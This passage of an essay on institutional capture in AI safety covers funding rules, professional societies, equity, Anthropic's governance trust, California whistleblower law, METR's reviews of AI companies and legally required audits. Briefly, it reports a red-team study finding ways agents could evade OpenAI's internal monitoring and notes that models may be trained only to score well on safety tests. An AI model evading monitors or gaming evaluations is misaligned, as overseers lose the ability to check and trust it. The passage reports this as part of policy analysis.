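The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several people to evaluate applications separately, and its procedure favours projects that at least one of them is keen to fund over projects that all of them find acceptable. An unpopular idea therefore needs one supporter instead of a majority. However, a fund that picks all its evaluators from one social circle will get less variety than it expects.

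Longer grants with fewer conditions would let researchers take up questions their funder had not thought of. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which paid them for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. These biologists published highly cited papers much more often than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary government grants, and were more likely to explore new subjects. The institute had picked its scientists carefully and paid them generously, so the length of the grants may explain only part of the difference.

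Secure funding can also protect bad work, as the Eugenics Record Office's endowment did. A funder that gives long grants therefore needs to give critics another chance to be heard.

The US National Science Foundation has a procedure of this kind. Every few years it invites a group of outside experts, called a Committee of Visitors, to examine one of its programmes. The committee reads files on both rejected and funded proposals, and the foundation publishes the committee's report with a reply. A large AI safety funder could ask outsiders to read 100 rejected and 100 successful applications and compare how it treated different agendas. This would also test Holly Elmore's claim about Coefficient's motives. The funder should fix the dates in advance and have somebody other than its grantmakers choose the reviewers, so that nobody can use the reviews to put off a decision, as John Merriam did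 at Carnegie.

### Professional bodies

AI safety has no professional society that controls who may practise. The nearest equivalent is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit that held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as its president. It brings together people who study catastrophic risks and people who study present harms, two groups that seldom write papers together. Unlike the early genetics societies, which were officially neutral, it urges lawmakers to act. But researchers don't have to belong to it to test a model, publish a paper or win a grant, so expelling them would do them little harm.

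The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics under which members should analyse the possible risks of the systems they evaluate and report dangers they notice. The association can expel members who break the code, but expelled members can still work in the field. Only a government, or funders and companies acting together, could give a society the power to exclude people from AI safety work altogether.

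Such power would be dangerous if the society tested beliefs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to join, of whom 800 think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and 200 doubt it. If the interviewers admit all the believers but only half the doubters, believers make up 80 per cent of the applicants and 89 per cent of the new members, who then interview the next applicants. A test of belief would also exclude the people most likely to notice a mistake that the others share.

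People with a strong shared belief can still publish results that count against it. METR was founded to study dangerous AI, and its staff generally expect rapid progress. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them faster. The early-2025 tools slowed them down by 19 per cent, and METR published this result prominently. A society could encourage this behaviour by requiring members to publish the result of every trial they register, whatever they had hoped to find. Members could follow this rule whether they think AI is harmless or expect disaster.

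Rules about conduct can still favour one side. For example, a ban on working for AI companies would exclude everyone who thinks safety researchers do the most good there.

### Shares and changes of job

A narrower rule would cover people who judge whether a company's models are safe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company's outside evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it. But AI companies pay their own safety staff partly in shares. An employee with $5 million in shares who honestly recommended delaying a model would lose $500,000 if the delay lowered the share price by 10 per cent.

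Companies could pay safety employees in cash instead of shares. They would probably have to offer higher salaries, because a safety job without shares would otherwise pay much less than a job improving the product. Employees paid in cash would also still have a job to lose. Companies can also use shares to silence people after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused.

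An evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a similar reason to judge it leniently. American law addresses this problem in accounting by barring a firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief financial officer, or another of its most senior finance staff, worked for the firm on that audit during the previous year. This rule disqualifies the firm but leaves the accountant free to change jobs. A similar rule would suit AI safety because California, where METR and most of the leading AI companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that keep people from working for a competitor or client.

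The field is small, and a strict waiting period would keep some knowledgeable people out of jobs where they are needed. A less restrictive rule would require evaluators to withdraw from a review as soon as they start discussing a job with the company under review, and to publicly disclose any move to that company within a year.

### Anthropic's trust

The people at the top of a company can overrule its safety staff, whatever the staff's contracts say. Anthropic tries to address this with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board. *Fortune* described the arrangement in October 2026 from the company's filing to go public. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so a rising share price does not make them richer. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except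 the election of those directors. They lose that control if their number in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the filing allows for amendments.

This protects Anthropic fairly well against outside shareholders who might want it to spend less on safety. It does little to correct a mistaken belief that the founders and trustees share. Under the trust's original design, existing trustees choose new ones, so they may pick people who think as they do. Unless the trustees have their own staff, they will also learn about the company mostly from its managers.

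Even a clear legal power may fail when used. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Anthropic's trustees have more formal power than L. C. Dunn, who could only advise Carnegie, but nobody has yet seen them use it against the founders' wishes.

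### Whistleblowers in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally and keep those who use it informed.

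The law would not obviously help an employee who thought the company was avoiding an important research question, since a gap in the research agenda is rarely a specific danger. Its list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include newspapers, although press coverage was needed to end the Tuskegee study. The law also seems not to cover an outside evaluator who works at the company's offices, because it protects only employees.

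### How far METR can criticise its hosts

Outside evaluators work for a separate organisation but depend on the company for access. METR published several reviews in autumn 2026 under different terms.

Anthropic had the right to veto one review altogether, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. They say that Anthropic removed nothing, and that its comments led to small changes in wording and method but changed no conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on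 examples it had kept out of the public version.

That is severe criticism from reviewers whose work Anthropic could have suppressed. Still, a veto can influence what people write even if nobody uses it, and the public might not hear about a review that a company blocked.

By the time this review appeared, Anthropic had agreed to better terms for later reviews. On 15 October it announced that a METR team would have access similar to its employees'. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that six people received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered.

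Anthropic used this power heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, and also thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then. Readers know what METR concluded but have to trust it on much of the reasoning, which limits the open criticism that Longino recommends.

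One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that the two researchers could read the company's code and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and published a shorter account describing several ways agents could have avoided monitoring. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but METR had not verified the fixes.

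Such criticism can have an effect. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. It also published an updated review alongside the original and explained the differences, so readers can see what METR thought before and after it talked to the company.

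METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies that gave it access shaped how it worked on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It held back some unflattering claims that it considered weak or marginal. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but an evaluator that has to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates may also come to judge more claims as weak.

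These reviews show that an evaluator with no company funding can publish embarrassing findings about a host and be invited back. They do not include the hardest case, in which the evaluator says that the risk is high and training should stop. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in both autumn reviews of the August report, so nobody knows whether a company would invite such an evaluator back.

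### Audits required by law

A law can require a company to give auditors access. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. If a company can choose its auditor each year, it may choose a lenient one, as the Gujarat factories seem to have done. A state could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

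It is less clear what the auditors should check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "auditing" assumes more than the science can yet support (Cotra, 2026). She argues that companies do not make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on a test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test.

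Auditors can still check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and told its board about any failures. But people might mistake a certificate for following procedures for proof of safety. To reduce that risk, auditors could list what they did not examine, and state separately whether the company followed its plan and whether they think the plan was good enough.

### Which rules address which route to capture

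Each of these rules leaves some routes to capture open, and a few narrow one route but widen another. In the table, "companies" means AI companies as employers and as controllers of access to their models. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, because hardly anyone has tested these rules in AI safety.

| Mechanism | Philanthropic funders | Companies | Governments | Metrics | Shared outlook |
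|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing company money | Can worsen dependence on them | Helps, but access remains | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Written grant criteria with recorded exceptions | Helps | No effect | Helps with public grants | Can worsen | Helps a little |
| Cap on one donor's share, phased in | Helps | Helps if companies donate | Helps if the state is the main funder | No effect | Little effect if donors think alike |
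| Long grants with few conditions | Helps | Helps a little | Helps with public grants | Helps | Can worsen |
| Partial lottery | Helps | No effect | Helps with public grants | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Outside review of a whole portfolio | Helps | No effect | Helps with public grants | Helps | Helps if reviewers include doubters |
| Entry tests based on belief | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Worsens |
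| Limits on shares and changes of job | No effect | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Trust that elects most of a company's board | No effect | Helps against outside shareholders | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Whistleblower protection | No effect | Helps with specific dangers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Access without a veto, with redactions disclosed | No effect | Helps | No effect | No effect | Helps a little |
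| Audits required by law | No effect | Helps, if companies do not pick the auditor | Can worsen if officials choose what counts | Can worsen | Little effect |
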